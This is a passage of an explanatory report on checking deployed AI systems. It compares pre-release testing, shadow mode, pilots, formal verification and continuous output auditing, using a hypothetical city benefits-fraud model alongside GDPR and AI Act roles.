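# Continuous auditing of deployed AI systems and the limits of testing before release

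## What requirements reviews, tests, monitoring and audits are

Public bodies and companies use artificial intelligence (AI) systems to rank job applicants, read medical scans, answer customers and flag paperwork for review. Most of these systems contain a model, a program that derives its rules from patterns in past data. Because no programmer wrote those rules, the specification is a poor guide to what the system will do. Organisations therefore also run the system on sample cases before release, measure what it does in daily use, or bring in an auditor. The names for these checks overlap, and people often confuse them.

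A hypothetical city receives 20,000 applications for benefits a year and has enough investigators to examine 1,000. It subscribes to a model that a software vendor hosts on its own servers. The city sends each application to the vendor, and the model scores it by how closely it resembles past applications that contained errors or fraud. Caseworkers investigate the applications with the highest scores. An investigation delays payment even when the investigator finds nothing wrong, and it can end in a refusal.

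### From written requirements to decisions about people

Engineers divide a system's life into stages, which together they call its life cycle. *Law & Compliance in AI Security & Data Protection* (Almada, 2025), a textbook commissioned by the European Data Protection Board (EDPB, which brings together the EU's data protection authorities), takes its stages from the international standard ISO/IEC 5338. They run from inception through design, evaluation and deployment to operation, and a checker has different evidence available at each stage.

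At inception, the city sets the requirements for the system. Almada defines a software requirement as a measurable condition that a system must meet before deployment. Some requirements concern the task itself, while others concern additional desirable properties, such as using no more personal data than necessary, a principle of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. The city might require that at least half of the flagged applications contain an error, and that the model never receives an applicant's nationality. The only evidence at this stage is in documents, namely the requirements, the contract and perhaps a data protection impact assessment (DPIA), which the GDPR requires before processing that is likely to carry a high risk for people.

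The vendor then chooses training data, a learning algorithm and a set of inputs, and trains the model on past applications with known outcomes. Almada points out that two systems built to the same requirements can have vastly different technical designs. The vendor now has the model, design records and a description of the training data, though teams that build in short cycles revise the requirements as they go and tend to write less down.

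Testing comes next. Software engineers test single components, the connections between components, the whole system under realistic conditions, and finally whether the intended users find it fit for use. For the model, the central test uses cases with known answers. Suppose the vendor has held back 2,000 old applications, all of which investigators once examined, and 200 of which contained errors. The model flags 100 of the 2,000, and 60 of those contained errors. Two standard measures follow:

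- *Precision*, the share of flagged cases that deserved the flag, is 60/100, or 60%.
- *Recall*, the share of deserving cases that the model caught, is 60/200, or 30%.

A random draw of 100 applications would have contained about ten errors, so the model looks useful, and it meets the city's requirement of one half. Both measures depend on ground truth, the correct answer or real outcome that someone compares each output with.

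On release, the model becomes part of a deployed system that also includes the data feeds, the settings, the interface and the people who act on the outputs. Almada holds that it makes no sense to speak of deploying a model, since a model is only a component. The city connects its database, sets the cut-off score and instructs its caseworkers. If the cut-off is a few points lower than in the tests, or a date arrives in the wrong format, the city investigates different people even though the model is the same one that passed. The evidence from this stage consists of settings, work instructions and staff training records.

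Once the system is running, the city collects logs of inputs and scores, investigators' findings, appeals and complaints. These records are the first evidence about current applicants. The city learns the truth about the 1,000 applications it investigates but almost nothing about the other 19,000, so it can calculate precision but not recall. If the test figures still held, about 1,400 faulty applications a year would go undetected, but the city's records could look the same if the real number were 3,000.

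### What each check observes

A requirements review examines the documents that set out what a system should do and how its makers designed it, but not how the system behaves. A reviewer could notice that the city never set a limit on differences between districts, or that the contract lets the vendor keep applicants' data indefinitely. But the reviewer could not learn from these documents that the model gives single parents higher scores, unless someone had already found and recorded this.

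Pre-deployment testing means running the system on chosen inputs before anyone uses it on real cases. The tester can include rare cases on purpose and usually knows the right answers, which are often unavailable after deployment. The results cover only the inputs and conditions the tester chose.

Monitoring is any measurement of a system while it is in use. The city might chart the average score, the share of applications flagged in each district, or the share of refusals that applicants overturn on appeal. It can do this without deciding what the figures should be. If the chart shows that the share flagged in one district has risen from 5% to 9%, the city has monitored a change, even if nobody looks at the chart or considers the change a fault.

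Mökander (2023), in *Auditing of AI*, describes an audit as a structured process that compares an entity's past or present behaviour with predefined standards, regulations or norms, and requires the auditor to be operationally independent of that entity. *Context and Symmetry in Auditing* (2026) defines auditing more briefly as comparing how AI systems behave with how they should. According to *Data Patching* (2026), auditors in practice need a way to observe some relationship between inputs and outputs, a standard, and an accountable actor who can explain or respond to a problem. The city's chart meets only the first of these conditions. It would become part of an audit if the city fixed a limit in advance (for example, that no district's rate may exceed one and a half times the city average), an independent person compared the figures with the limit, and a named official had to explain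 any breach.

Auditors can work from documents, tests or monitoring data, so an audit may take place before or after release. An activity is an audit if it judges something against a norm and ends with a finding. The finding does not fix anything by itself. Audits produce information, as Diakopoulos (2026) stresses in *Auditing AI Behavior*, and other people still have to understand and use it.

Most audits happen once or at intervals. A continuous audit repeats automatically, or nearly so, on current outputs and reports deviations soon after they occur. Minkkinen and colleagues (2022) adapted the idea from financial and IT auditing to AI. For the city, this could mean comparing every district's rate with the limit each night and reporting any breach to the responsible official the next morning. A dashboard with no limit to check against and no official to notify is still only monitoring,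 even if it refreshes every second.

### Auditing a technology and auditing an organisation

Auditors of AI do two different jobs. In a technology audit, they examine what the system does with its inputs. Mökander traces this method partly to field experiments on discrimination. Bertrand and Mullainathan (2004) answered job advertisements with similar fictitious résumés, varied whether the name sounded white or black, and found that résumés with white-sounding names got 50% more callbacks. An auditor with access to the city's account could test the vendor's model the same way, by submitting pairs of invented applications that differ only in the surname. These audits are good at exposing unlawful differences in treatment, and outsiders can often run them without the maker's help, but they are much worse at explaining what caused a difference.

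A process audit examines the organisation. The auditor asks how the vendor assembles its training data, trains its staff, tests a new version and decides to release it. The auditor may well find the cause of a problem, for example that all the training cases came from two districts, but only if the vendor gives access to its files. The files may also be wrong. Almada gives several reasons why documentation stops matching the software: some systems go on learning in use, developers leave features undocumented, and updates make the text out of date.

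Findings from the two kinds of audit also go out of date at different speeds. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) looks at governance audits, which rely mainly on interviews, document review and walkthroughs of procedures. Their findings last longer because organisations seldom change who holds authority over what, but they can become disconnected from technical reality. An update may make findings about a system obsolete, as *Data Patching* points out. A vendor could therefore have a current audit of its release procedure and an outdated audit of the model it released last week. Mökander concludes that a workable audit needs elements of both kinds. That seems right for the city too, because paired applications could reveal a difference in outcomes between surnames, and the vendor's training records could help explain it.

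How far an auditor gets also depends on access. Almada follows Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), who distinguish three levels:

- In a white-box audit, the auditor can inspect the model's internal parameters and change them to see what happens.
- In a black-box audit, the auditor can only submit inputs and read outputs, and cannot confirm that the copy under examination has the same settings as the one in real use.
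- In an outside-the-box audit, the auditor studies documents and the development process, and never touches the system.

An outside-the-box audit may be little more than a requirements review that also applies a norm and reports a finding. Writers disagree about what "audit" should cover. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) reserves the word for the technology side and calls the two sides together "assurance", while Mökander uses "audit" for either side. A vendor's claim to have passed an audit therefore means little unless the reader knows what the auditor examined.

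### Who answers for the system, and who can see it

In European law, the GDPR and the 2024 EU AI Act each assign different duties to two roles. Under the GDPR, the *controller* is whoever decides why and how to process personal data, and a *processor* is whoever processes the data on a controller's behalf. The controller has the heavier duties. Under the AI Act, the *provider* is whoever places an AI system on the market or puts it into service under their own name, and the *deployer* is whoever uses it under their own authority.

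For the daily scoring of applications, the vendor is the provider under the AI Act and the processor under the GDPR, while the city is the deployer and the controller. Almada notes that a developer who sells AI as a hosted service may be a processor for its customers' use of it. The roles don't match this way for other activities, because the two laws assign them on different grounds. The AI Act is a product safety regulation, as Fazlioglu (2026) explains in *EU AI Act*, while the GDPR directly protects a fundamental right. A product's maker and user usually stay the same, but roles under the GDPR depend on each use of personal data, so one company can be a controller for one use and a processor for another.

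| What happens to the data | City under the GDPR | Vendor under the GDPR | Roles under the AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| The vendor trains the model on personal data that it selected itself | None | Controller | Vendor is provider |
| The model scores the city's applications | Controller | Processor | Vendor is provider, city is deployer |
| The vendor retrains the model for the city, on the city's detailed instructions | Controller | Processor | Vendor is provider, city is deployer |
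| The vendor uses the city's applications to improve the product it sells to others | Controller for handing the data over | Controller | Vendor is provider, city is deployer |

For development work, Almada argues that a developer's role depends on how much discretion it has. A developer that only carries out a buyer's detailed instructions is a processor, while one with full discretion is a controller. Many cases lie in between, and there the developer and buyer may be joint controllers. The EDPB's *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026), a consultation draft, likewise call for a case-by-case analysis of each processing operation. Roles can also shift under the AI Act. If the city builds its own model, it is controller, provider and deployer at once.

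Longer supply chains make the problem worse. IAPP's *Joint guidelines on GDPR-AI Act interplay to come soon, EDPS says* cites Anahita Valakche of Microsoft, who described companies that fine-tune several models, combine them into different systems and connect those to other systems. The city's vendor may itself rent a model from a larger company. The European Commission and the EDPB have been working on joint guidelines about how the GDPR and the AI Act fit together. In June 2026, IAPP's *A view from Brussels* reported that they could adopt the final version by the end of the year.

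Being legally responsible for a system doesn't guarantee being able to see all of it. The vendor can see the model, the training data, the test results and every version change, along with the applications and scores that pass through its servers. It doesn't learn what the investigators found unless the city sends back the results. The city has those results and the appeals, and it knows how its caseworkers treat a high score. It can't see inside the model, and it may not know when the model changes unless the contract requires the vendor to announce updates. Almada observes that vendors withhold such information partly because they fear customers will copy the product, and that buyers often face contracts they can only accept or reject. Applicants see only a letter and a delay. An outside auditor sees what the city or the vendor hands over and what applicants are willing to share.

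To avoid investigating the wrong people, some would have the city put most of its effort into checking the system thoroughly before release, before mistakes affect any applicant. Others expect the most serious faults to appear only in use, so they would audit the outputs continuously. A third group doesn't trust the city or the vendor to judge their own work and wants outsiders to do the auditing. These views can be combined, but time, money and access are limited, and the choice between them depends on three questions that evidence can help settle. Do good results in tests predict good results in use? Can an auditor judge outputs reliably month after month, when the right answers come late or never and the figures also vary by chance? How much of this does the law already require, and of whom?

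## The case for checking a system before release

People who favour thorough checks before release think the maker should have to show that a system is safe enough before anyone's benefits or medical care depends on it. They usually cite medicine as a precedent. Galdon Clavell (2024), in *AI Auditing*, a report for the EDPB, recounts how a medicine called Elixir Sulfanilamide killed 107 people in the United States, and how Congress responded in 1938 with a law that made companies show a drug was safe before selling it. The US regulator later refused to approve thalidomide, a sedative sold in Europe for women in early pregnancy, because the manufacturer had not established basic facts about how the drug acted and how toxic it was. The regulator could refuse on those grounds without first discovering that thalidomide harmed unborn children. In Europe, many babies died and thousands more had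 severe health problems from birth.

Supporters of licensing for the most advanced AI models also demand checks before release. *Certified Safe* (2024) quotes testimony to the US Senate by Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, in favour of "pre-deployment risk assessments", and by Jason Matheny, chief executive of the research organisation RAND, that "we need to have certain guarantees of security before [models] are deployed". *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) models such a regime on aviation, medicines and nuclear power, where a company must demonstrate safety before it gets permission to proceed.

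### From a hazard to a test

To demonstrate safety, a maker has to connect each hazard to evidence about it. Engineers call this traceability, which means that a reader can follow written records from a hazard to the test that covers it, or from a test to the reason it exists. Galdon Clavell wants "complete traceability of all the design decisions", with every decision analysed in advance.

A method from the University of York shows what such a chain looks like for a learned model. Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021), in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, use a driverless car as one of their examples:

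1. Safety engineers state what the car needs. When it is 50 metres from a crossing, it must identify pedestrians on or near the crossing in their correct positions.
2. The team turns this into something it can measure on a model. The model must detect any person in the defined area with an accuracy of at least 0.93 and give positions to within 5 pixels, whatever the person's pose and in all the lighting the car will meet.
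3. Those figures determine what data the team needs, such as images from the height at which the car carries its camera, in sunlight, under cloud, by headlight on rural roads and under street lamps.
4. The team divides the data into three sets. Developers build and tune the model with two of them, and the third serves only for the final verification.

If the model then misses people at night, the team can trace the failure to an earlier stage. The data may include too few night images, or the requirement may need to change. Hawkins and colleagues expect this and let any stage reopen an earlier one. They also describe a model by the AI company DeepMind for detecting acute kidney failure, for which 93.6% of the training data came from male patients. A written requirement for balance between the sexes would have exposed the problem before training.

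The city could trace its own requirements to hazards in this way. The hazard is that someone who made no mistake waits weeks for money, so the city requires that at least half of the flagged applications contain errors, both overall and in every district. In the vendor's test, 60 of the 100 flagged applications contained errors. Suppose 20 of the 100 came from one district and only 6 of those contained errors. The model passes overall but fails in that district, at 30%. Twenty cases is a small sample, but it is enough reason for the vendor to re-examine its training data, and before release the only consequence is some retraining.

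In ordinary software, an engineer can point to the lines of code that carry out a requirement. A learned model gets its parameters from training data, so tracing a parameter to a requirement means tracing the data, as *Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems* (2023) explains. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) notes that engineers can link a requirement to training data and test cases, but usually not to the part of the model that meets it, so they can show that particular examples work but not that every case the requirement covers will.

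### The written assessment, and whether anyone means it

The data protection impact assessment (DPIA) brings this evidence together before processing starts, while the city can still reject the system. *Fairness and Accountability for AI*, a chapter of Almada's textbook, explains that the controller should base the DPIA partly on the developer's instructions for use, which often give the system's limits and the conditions for using it safely. The developer will probably need its own assessment before it trains on personal data. Suppose the instructions say that the vendor tested the model only on online applications, but the city also accepts paper forms, which clerks type in. Whoever writes the city's assessment should notice the mismatch, and the city can then exclude paper forms from the scoring or ask for another test.

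Critics reply that in practice nobody notices, because the review has turned into paperwork. Galdon Clavell partly agrees, noting that legal teams often write these assessments without access to the technical process or the skills to judge it. The report's remedy is an "AI leaflet", modelled on the leaflet in a box of medicine, which the technical team that made the decisions fills in and the maker publishes with the product. This would put the right people in charge of the form, but engineers can fill in forms carelessly too. A better safeguard is to require every claim in the assessment to refer to a test that the system could have failed. This would rule out claims like "We have taken steps to ensure accuracy" in favour of ones like "At least half of the flags in each district were correct", which can be checked and is false in the example above.

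### Shadow mode and pilots

Even a well-chosen test set consists of cases from the past. In shadow mode, the finished system runs on live cases as they arrive, but its outputs don't reach the people who make the decisions. Hospitals call this a silent trial. According to *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence*, silent trials have received less attention than the development work before them and the clinical studies after them.

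A Toronto team's experience is a good argument for checking a system before release. *The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) describes a model that read ultrasound images of infants' swollen kidneys and predicted which ones had an obstruction that would need surgery. On held-back data it scored 0.90 on AUROC, the probability that the model ranks a random obstructed kidney above a random unobstructed one (0.5 is no better than a coin toss). From August to December 2020, researchers ran the model on 523 kidneys of new patients while the doctors, who never saw the predictions, treated the children as usual. The model marked every kidney as obstructed, and its score fell to 0.50.

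The team first suspected differences in the patients, who were younger than those in the training data and more often had the obstruction on the right side. Giving the model the age and side raised the score only to 0.51. The main cause was the image format. The training images were JPEG files, while the new ones were PNG files. Once the researchers saved the new images as JPEGs, the score rose to 0.85, and a retrained version reached 0.91 in a second silent trial. The original test, run on old data, had not revealed these problems, but the team found them before any doctor had acted on a prediction.

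Shadow mode also keeps predictions from affecting the outcomes they are checked against. Once officials act on a prediction, they change the outcome, which makes it hard to tell whether the prediction was correct. *Preventing Eviction-Caused Homelessness through ML-Informed Distribution of Rental Assistance* (2024) describes a model that identifies tenants at risk of homelessness so that Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, can offer them help with the rent. In September 2022 the researchers used it to list 100 people, while the county continued to allocate help through its existing process. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) reports that 22 of the 100 had used homelessness services within a year, close to the 20% the researchers expected, so the earlier tests had predicted well in this case. The drawback was that, in shadow mode, the model could not direct help to 17 people whom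 the existing process missed.

The city could use such a period to measure recall, which it won't be able to determine from its records after release. Suppose it draws its 1,000 investigations at random for a year while the model scores every application in shadow mode. If the vendor's test figures hold, the 1,000 will include about 100 faulty applications. The model will have flagged about 50 of the 1,000, 30 of them correctly, so its recall would be 30 out of 100. However, the random investigations would find only about 100 faulty applications that year, while 1,000 investigations chosen by the model would have found about 600.

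Shadow mode can't show how caseworkers respond to a high score, because it hides the scores from them. To find out, the city needs a limited pilot, perhaps in one district for three months. Software companies do something similar with what *Reshaping the SDLC for Data- and AI-Centric Systems* (2026) calls canary releases. They send a small fraction of live traffic to the new version and compare its quality, speed and cost with those of the old one. A pilot still exposes people to the system's mistakes, but it affects fewer people than a full release would.

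How much these stages add depends on the fault. *Governed Capability Evolution* (2026) reports an experiment with faulty upgrades to AI components, using robots as the case study. Tests in an isolated environment made 60% of the detections and shadow mode made the other 40%. The isolated tests caught every case in which the robot had become worse at recovering from errors, but none in which its repeated attempts had become unstable, a fault that depended on live timing. These figures come from one experimental set-up, so the split would differ elsewhere. *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, a 2026 review, found that silent trials have no standard method. Melissa McCradden, one of the Toronto researchers, now leads a project to write guidelines for them. Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* reports that she wants silent trials to become mandatory before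 hospitals adopt an AI tool.

A vendor may still make its own test too easy, since it picks the cases, the measures and the pass mark, and it has a product to sell. Shadow mode takes away the choice of cases, because the vendor has no say in who applies for benefits next month. The city can take away the other choices by writing the measures and the pass mark into the contract before the trial starts. Licensing proposals go further. *Certified Safe* describes a framework by the US senators Blumenthal and Hawley under which regulators could audit any company that seeks a licence. None of this fully solves the problem. The Toronto team published its own failure, but a vendor with a sale at stake might quietly stop the trial instead, so someone else has to be able to see the results.

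### Why not release first and watch closely?

The strongest reason to check a system before release is that some harms can't be undone. If a city wrongly refuses a family's benefits, it can pay the arrears later, but it can't give back the flat they lost while waiting. *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023) applies this argument to the most capable models, which someone could steal or leak even before release. A developer can't recall copies that other people already have, so the paper suggests that licences may be necessary for development as well as deployment.

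Monitoring also takes time, and the system affects people in the meantime. At a precision of 60%, about 33 of the 83 applicants whom the city investigates each month have done nothing wrong. If a fault cuts precision to 30%, the number rises to 58. If the city takes three months to notice, it will have delayed payments to 75 more people for no reason, making them test subjects without their consent. Kwong and colleagues give a medical example, the Epic Sepsis Model, which hospitals had widely adopted before an outside evaluation found that it predicted sepsis poorly.

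Testing before release can also cover rare inputs. If a type of application makes up one in 10,000, the city receives two a year, so monitoring would need decades to collect a useful sample, while a tester can write 200 in a day. *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research* requires this kind of stress test before the outputs of an imaging system reach clinicians, using scans distorted by metal implants and scans of anatomy unlike anything in the training data. Testers also have time to establish the right answers carefully. Hawkins and colleagues cite a study of eye scans in which the same model made 30% fewer errors once the three specialists who labelled the images settled their disagreements by discussion instead of majority vote. Few organisations could have specialists label every live case this way.

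Finally, a system is easier to change before release. In a British study, *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection*, the results of a shadow-mode period went into the system's settings and its safety file before any radiologist saw an output. Once the city has signed the contract, trained its caseworkers and ended the old process, it will be tempted to accept a fault that it would have rejected a year earlier.

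### What a proof can settle

Some requirements can be checked conclusively before release, such as the city's rule that the model never receives an applicant's nationality. An engineer can inspect the data feed and confirm that the field is absent, and no future application will change that as long as the feed stays the same. The same approach might have prevented the Toronto fault. *Reshaping the SDLC for Data- and AI-Centric Systems* recommends that training and live use share the code that prepares data, which rules out such a mismatch.

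For ordinary software, engineers can go much further with formal verification, which proves mathematically that a program has a stated property for every input the proof covers. It used to take experts years. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how the company and its partner Theorem used the AI model Claude to prove security properties of 123 open-source libraries, which are collections of reusable code. They started from existing fuzz tests, which feed a program huge numbers of generated inputs to see whether it crashes. They restated what each test checked as a property of the compiled program, Claude wrote a proof, and the proof checker Rocq verified it. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the work took a few weeks, and Claude also patched bugs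 it found. The proofs cover 239 entry points and show that the programs exit normally on any input under 64 megabytes. There are more than 2^500,000,000 such inputs, far too many for a fuzz test to try.

It doesn't matter that an AI wrote the proofs, because the checker rejects any invalid proof, however plausible it looks, as Kleppmann (2025) points out in *Prediction*. The proofs' value depends on the property they establish. They assume a single-threaded program on a mathematical model of a RISC-V processor running Linux, with a fixed amount of memory. A library could meet the property and still return a wrong answer every time, as long as it didn't crash. Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue in *The proof is in the spec* that as proofs get easier to produce, the hard part becomes stating the right thing to prove. Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026) examined a benchmark for verified programming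 and found arguably mistaken specifications in 80 of its 161 entries, all of which the benchmark's makers had accepted.

Wayne (2026) writes in *What TLA+ can and can't check* that "to verify a property, we need to have a property to verify". "Treats applicants fairly" is not yet specific enough to verify, because it could mean flagging only the applications that contain errors or flagging the same share of applications in every district, and a proof can't settle which. Suppose a city has two districts with 1,000 applications each, and 50 contain errors in the first and 150 in the second. A perfect model flags 50 and 150, so people in the second district are investigated three times as often. If the city instead requires equal rates and flags 100 in each, it investigates 50 blameless people in the first district and misses 50 errors in the second.

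Suppose the city chooses to require that at least half of the flags in each district be correct. That requirement is precise, but nobody can prove from the model alone that it will be met. A proof that a program won't crash can cover every input, because crashing depends on the program, the machine and the input. The share of next year's flags that are correct also depends on who applies and what mistakes they make, so a proof would have to rest on uncertain assumptions about future applicants. Some narrower claims can be proved. If the model never reads surnames, changing the surname alone can't change the score, but a postcode may still stand in for ethnic origin. Hawkins and colleagues call the distance between what people intend and what the written requirements capture a "semantic gap", and they consider it significant wherever a model takes over complex judgements from an accountable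 human. The city can ask for proofs about the software that carries applications to the model and back, but it has to rely mostly on samples to check how the model treats applicants.

### What this view leaves to monitoring

Serious supporters of checks before release don't claim that these are enough. Galdon Clavell accepts that a leaflet about a changing system may soon be out of date and wants audits alongside it. The last stage for a new drug is safety monitoring after approval. *Artificial Intelligence for Precision Antiarrhythmic Drug Therapy in Atrial Fibrillation* sets out six stages for a model that helps doctors choose heart drugs. They start with tests on old records, move through a silent trial and a randomised trial, and end with surveillance for drift, inequity, safety events and changes in clinical practice. *Reshaping the SDLC for Data- and AI-Centric Systems* acknowledges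 that tests on stored data can't fully predict live behaviour.

The case for checking a system before release is weakest for updates. If a system must be checked before release, so must each new version, and *Governed Capability Evolution* does put every upgrade through isolated tests and shadow mode. This works for faults that appear within seconds, like a robot's unstable retries. But in Allegheny County, the researchers had to wait a year to learn whether their predictions were right. A vendor that ships a new model every three months can't give each one a year in shadow mode, so the city will sometimes have to make decisions with a new version before anyone can measure its accuracy, and measure it in use.

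## The case for auditing outputs while a system is in use

Accountants faced a similar problem long before AI developers did. By the late 1980s, large companies recorded transactions on computers all day, but auditors still performed most audits once a year. Continuous auditing grew out of attempts to close that gap. Its supporters in AI accept testing before release, but argue that even a good test doesn't settle how a system will behave later, so someone has to keep checking its outputs.

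### An idea from accounting

*Continuous Auditing of Database Applications* (Groomer and Murthy, 1989, reprinted in 2018) proposed building the audit into the software through "embedded audit modules", sections of code inside a company's programs that continuously record information an auditor would want. *The Continuous Audit of Online Systems* (Vasarhelyi and Halper, 1991, reprinted in 2018) described a system that AT&T Bell Laboratories had developed for AT&T's internal auditors. Vasarhelyi and Halper complained that under annual audits "audit data may be gathered long after economic events are recorded".

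*Continuous Auditing* (Chan, Chiu and Vasarhelyi, 2018), a collection of the field's main papers, includes an account of how the AT&T system worked. It copied figures from existing reports into a database, so the auditors didn't have to alter the system they were auditing. It compared the actual figures with a standard, displayed the results as graphs and raised an alarm when the two differed too much. In this approach, which auditors call audit by exception, the program checks every transaction instead of a sample, and people look only at the ones that break a rule.

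The same collection describes a pilot at Siemens. Every night, a program compared the control settings in the company's accounting software with an approved baseline and alerted auditors to any change. Under the original audit plan, auditors had reviewed those settings once every 18 to 24 months. The researchers judged that they could turn about 62% of the controls into rules for a program to check, leaving the rest for people.

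The effect of continuous auditing so far is less clear. *Putting Continuous Auditing Theory into Practice* (Alles, Kogan and Vasarhelyi, 2018) cites a 2006 survey in which half of the responding firms used some form of it. Chan and colleagues nevertheless describe its adoption as nominal and acknowledge that nobody had yet studied empirically whether it improves audit quality.

Minkkinen, Laine and Mäntymäki (2022), in *Continuous Auditing of Artificial Intelligence*, applied the idea to AI. They use the term only for the electronic system that continuously and automatically checks the AI against norms and standards, although human auditors still work alongside it. From earlier definitions they derived six criteria and gave each existing tool or framework one point for every criterion it met:

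- It works in real time or nearly so.
- It repeats the audit regularly.
- It collects and evaluates data.
- It runs automatically.
- It judges against criteria fixed in advance.
- It serves to meet a legal requirement.

Only about a fifth of the frameworks surveyed scored five or six points, and about half scored two or fewer. Repeating the audit regularly was the rarest feature. The scoring was generous, since two of the frameworks with five points didn't repeat the audit at all. The survey covers the tools of 2022, but it also identified a lasting difficulty. A program can check fairness only once someone has defined it precisely, whereas accounting systems check items like invoices and purchase orders, which either match or don't.

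Continuous auditing is worthwhile only if requirements and tests leave important questions unanswered. Supporters give seven reasons to think they do. The obvious reply to each is that the vendor should have run a better test, but this reply is much stronger against some reasons than others.

### Training on a stand-in

The city wants to find applications that contain errors or fraud, but its database doesn't record which ones do. It records which applicants investigators penalised, so the vendor trains the model to predict penalties as a proxy, or measurable stand-in, for errors and fraud. *Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI* (Raman, Shen and colleagues, 2025) mentions medical models that use past costs as a proxy for illness. People who have trouble getting treatment have lower costs, so such a model can wrongly rate them as healthy.

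Suppose two districts each send in 1,000 applications, and 100 in each contain errors. Investigators looked harder in the first district and penalised 80 people there, but only 40 in the second. A model trained on these penalties learns to rate applicants from the first district as twice as risky. The vendor's test appears to confirm this rating because the held-back cases come from the same records. A model could get every test case right and still only reproduce the investigators' uneven checking.

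A better test would fix this. If investigators re-examined random samples from both districts with equal care, they would find errors in about 10% of each. A continuous audit might do worse, because it relies on the same proxy if it compares the model's flags with new penalties. Live use does provide some independent evidence, such as appeals. If appeal panels overturn 30% of penalties in one district and 10% in the other, the city has reason to doubt the penalties. The proxy problem is still mainly a reason to get better ground truth, both before and after release.

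### Many models pass the same test

Suppose the vendor trains its model twice on the same data and changes only the random numbers that set the starting values. Both versions get 60 of their 100 flags right in the test, but they may flag different people next month. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls a training process underspecified if it could produce many different models that do equally well on held-back data, so the test gives no grounds for choosing between them.

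One of their examples is a standard model of an epidemic. It assumes that an infected person infects β others a day at first and stays infectious for D days on average. In the early weeks, cases grow at the rate β − 1/D, and the early data can determine only that difference. The growth rate is 0.2 a day if β is 0.3 and D is 10 days, but also if β is 0.7 and D is 2 days, so both versions fit the early data equally well. But the first predicts that about 30% of the population will be infected at once at the peak, and the second predicts less than 5%.

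D'Amour and colleagues found the same problem in much larger models. They trained 50 image classifiers that differed only in their random starting point. On the standard test, their accuracy averaged about 76%, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the same images, the average fell to about 20% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. A classifier's score on the standard test was a poor predictor of its score on the pixelated images.

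In another experiment, the researchers trained 100 versions of a language model to judge how similar two sentences were. All the versions did about equally well on the standard test. They then measured how closely each version's associations between jobs and gender matched the real share of women in those jobs, and the correlation ranged from 0.3 to 0.7. A buyer who saw only the standard test scores could have bought a version at either end of that range.

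Underspecification may produce a different fault in each training run, whereas a flaw in the data tends to produce the same fault in every run. D'Amour and colleagues cite an example of a data flaw, a skin cancer model that relied on the ink marks doctors draw around suspicious spots. Any model trained to do well on those images would tend to learn that shortcut.

The researchers discovered these differences with stress tests, which use inputs chosen to probe a particular behaviour, so better tests clearly help. They recommend testing explicitly for every behaviour that the ordinary test doesn't guarantee. But a tester has to think of a behaviour before testing for it. In their study of eye scans, two models had almost the same calibration (the match between predicted and actual frequencies) on four familiar types of camera, but differed markedly on a fifth. A tester who doesn't know that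 a clinic will buy the fifth camera will miss the problem. Stress test results also stop applying when the vendor retrains the model, even if the new version's standard score is the same.

### A different mix of cases

A model can be just as good at recognising errors as it was in the test and still produce far more false alarms. Suppose one flags 80% of the faulty applications (its sensitivity, another name for recall) and correctly leaves alone 90% of the sound ones (its specificity). The share of its flags that are right also depends on how common errors are:

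| Per 1,000 applications | 10% contain errors | 2% contain errors |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty applications | 100 | 20 |
| Faulty applications flagged | 80 | 16 |
| Sound applications flagged | 90 | 98 |
| Share of flags that are right | 80 of 170, or 47% | 16 of 114, or 14% |

This could easily happen to the city. The vendor tested its model only on applications that investigators had examined, and investigators tend to examine the ones that look suspicious. If 10% of the test applications contained errors, the rate among all applications might be only 2%. In the test, the model caught 30% of the faulty applications and wrongly flagged about 2.2% of the sound ones. With 20,000 applications and an error rate of 2%, it would flag about 556 people. Only 120 of those flags, or 22%, would be right, far below the half that the city requires.

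Before release, the vendor could have calculated what share of the model's flags would be correct, using the sensitivity and specificity from its test and an error rate estimated from a random sample of current applications. That would have solved the problem of badly chosen test cases, but it couldn't rule out later changes. A simpler form might reduce the error rate next year, or a new benefit might attract applicants who make mistakes unlike any in the model's data, which would change the sensitivity and specificity too. The city has to keep sampling applications to detect such changes.

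### Cut-offs and caseworkers

The city's investigators can examine 1,000 cases a year. If the model flags only 556 people, a manager may lower the cut-off score to give the investigators more cases. The model stays the same, but the people added are even less likely to have made a mistake than the first 556.

A score's effect also depends on how caseworkers interpret it. Suppose two districts each receive 100 flags, of which 60 are right. In the first, caseworkers treat a flag as a reason to check the papers and clear the 40 people who did nothing wrong. In the second, they treat it as a sign of guilt and refuse payment to 20 of the 40 people wrongly flagged there. The model is equally accurate in both places. Raman and colleagues point out that the people who receive such outputs in policing and hiring differ in how sceptical they are and how free they are to disagree. They also describe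 speech recognition that makes more mistakes with some groups of speakers. In a private note such a mistake may not matter much, but in a courtroom transcript it becomes part of the official record.

A limited pilot can reveal many of these problems, but caseworkers' habits change. They may stop reading the papers carefully after finding the model right twenty times in a row, or when the office is short of staff. An auditor can detect this only by comparing final decisions as well as scores, since the scores may not change. Pilots therefore answer only part of this objection, because their results reflect the staff and workload at the time.

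### Predictions that change what they predict

If a navigation service predicts light traffic on a road, drivers switch to that road and it fills up. If a video site predicts that someone will like a video and displays it prominently, that person is more likely to watch it. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) uses these examples to explain performativity, the influence of a prediction on the thing it predicts. Economists have debated the problem since 1928, when Oskar Morgenstern argued that it made economic forecasting impossible. In ordinary machine learning, by contrast, developers assume that the model has no effect on the data.

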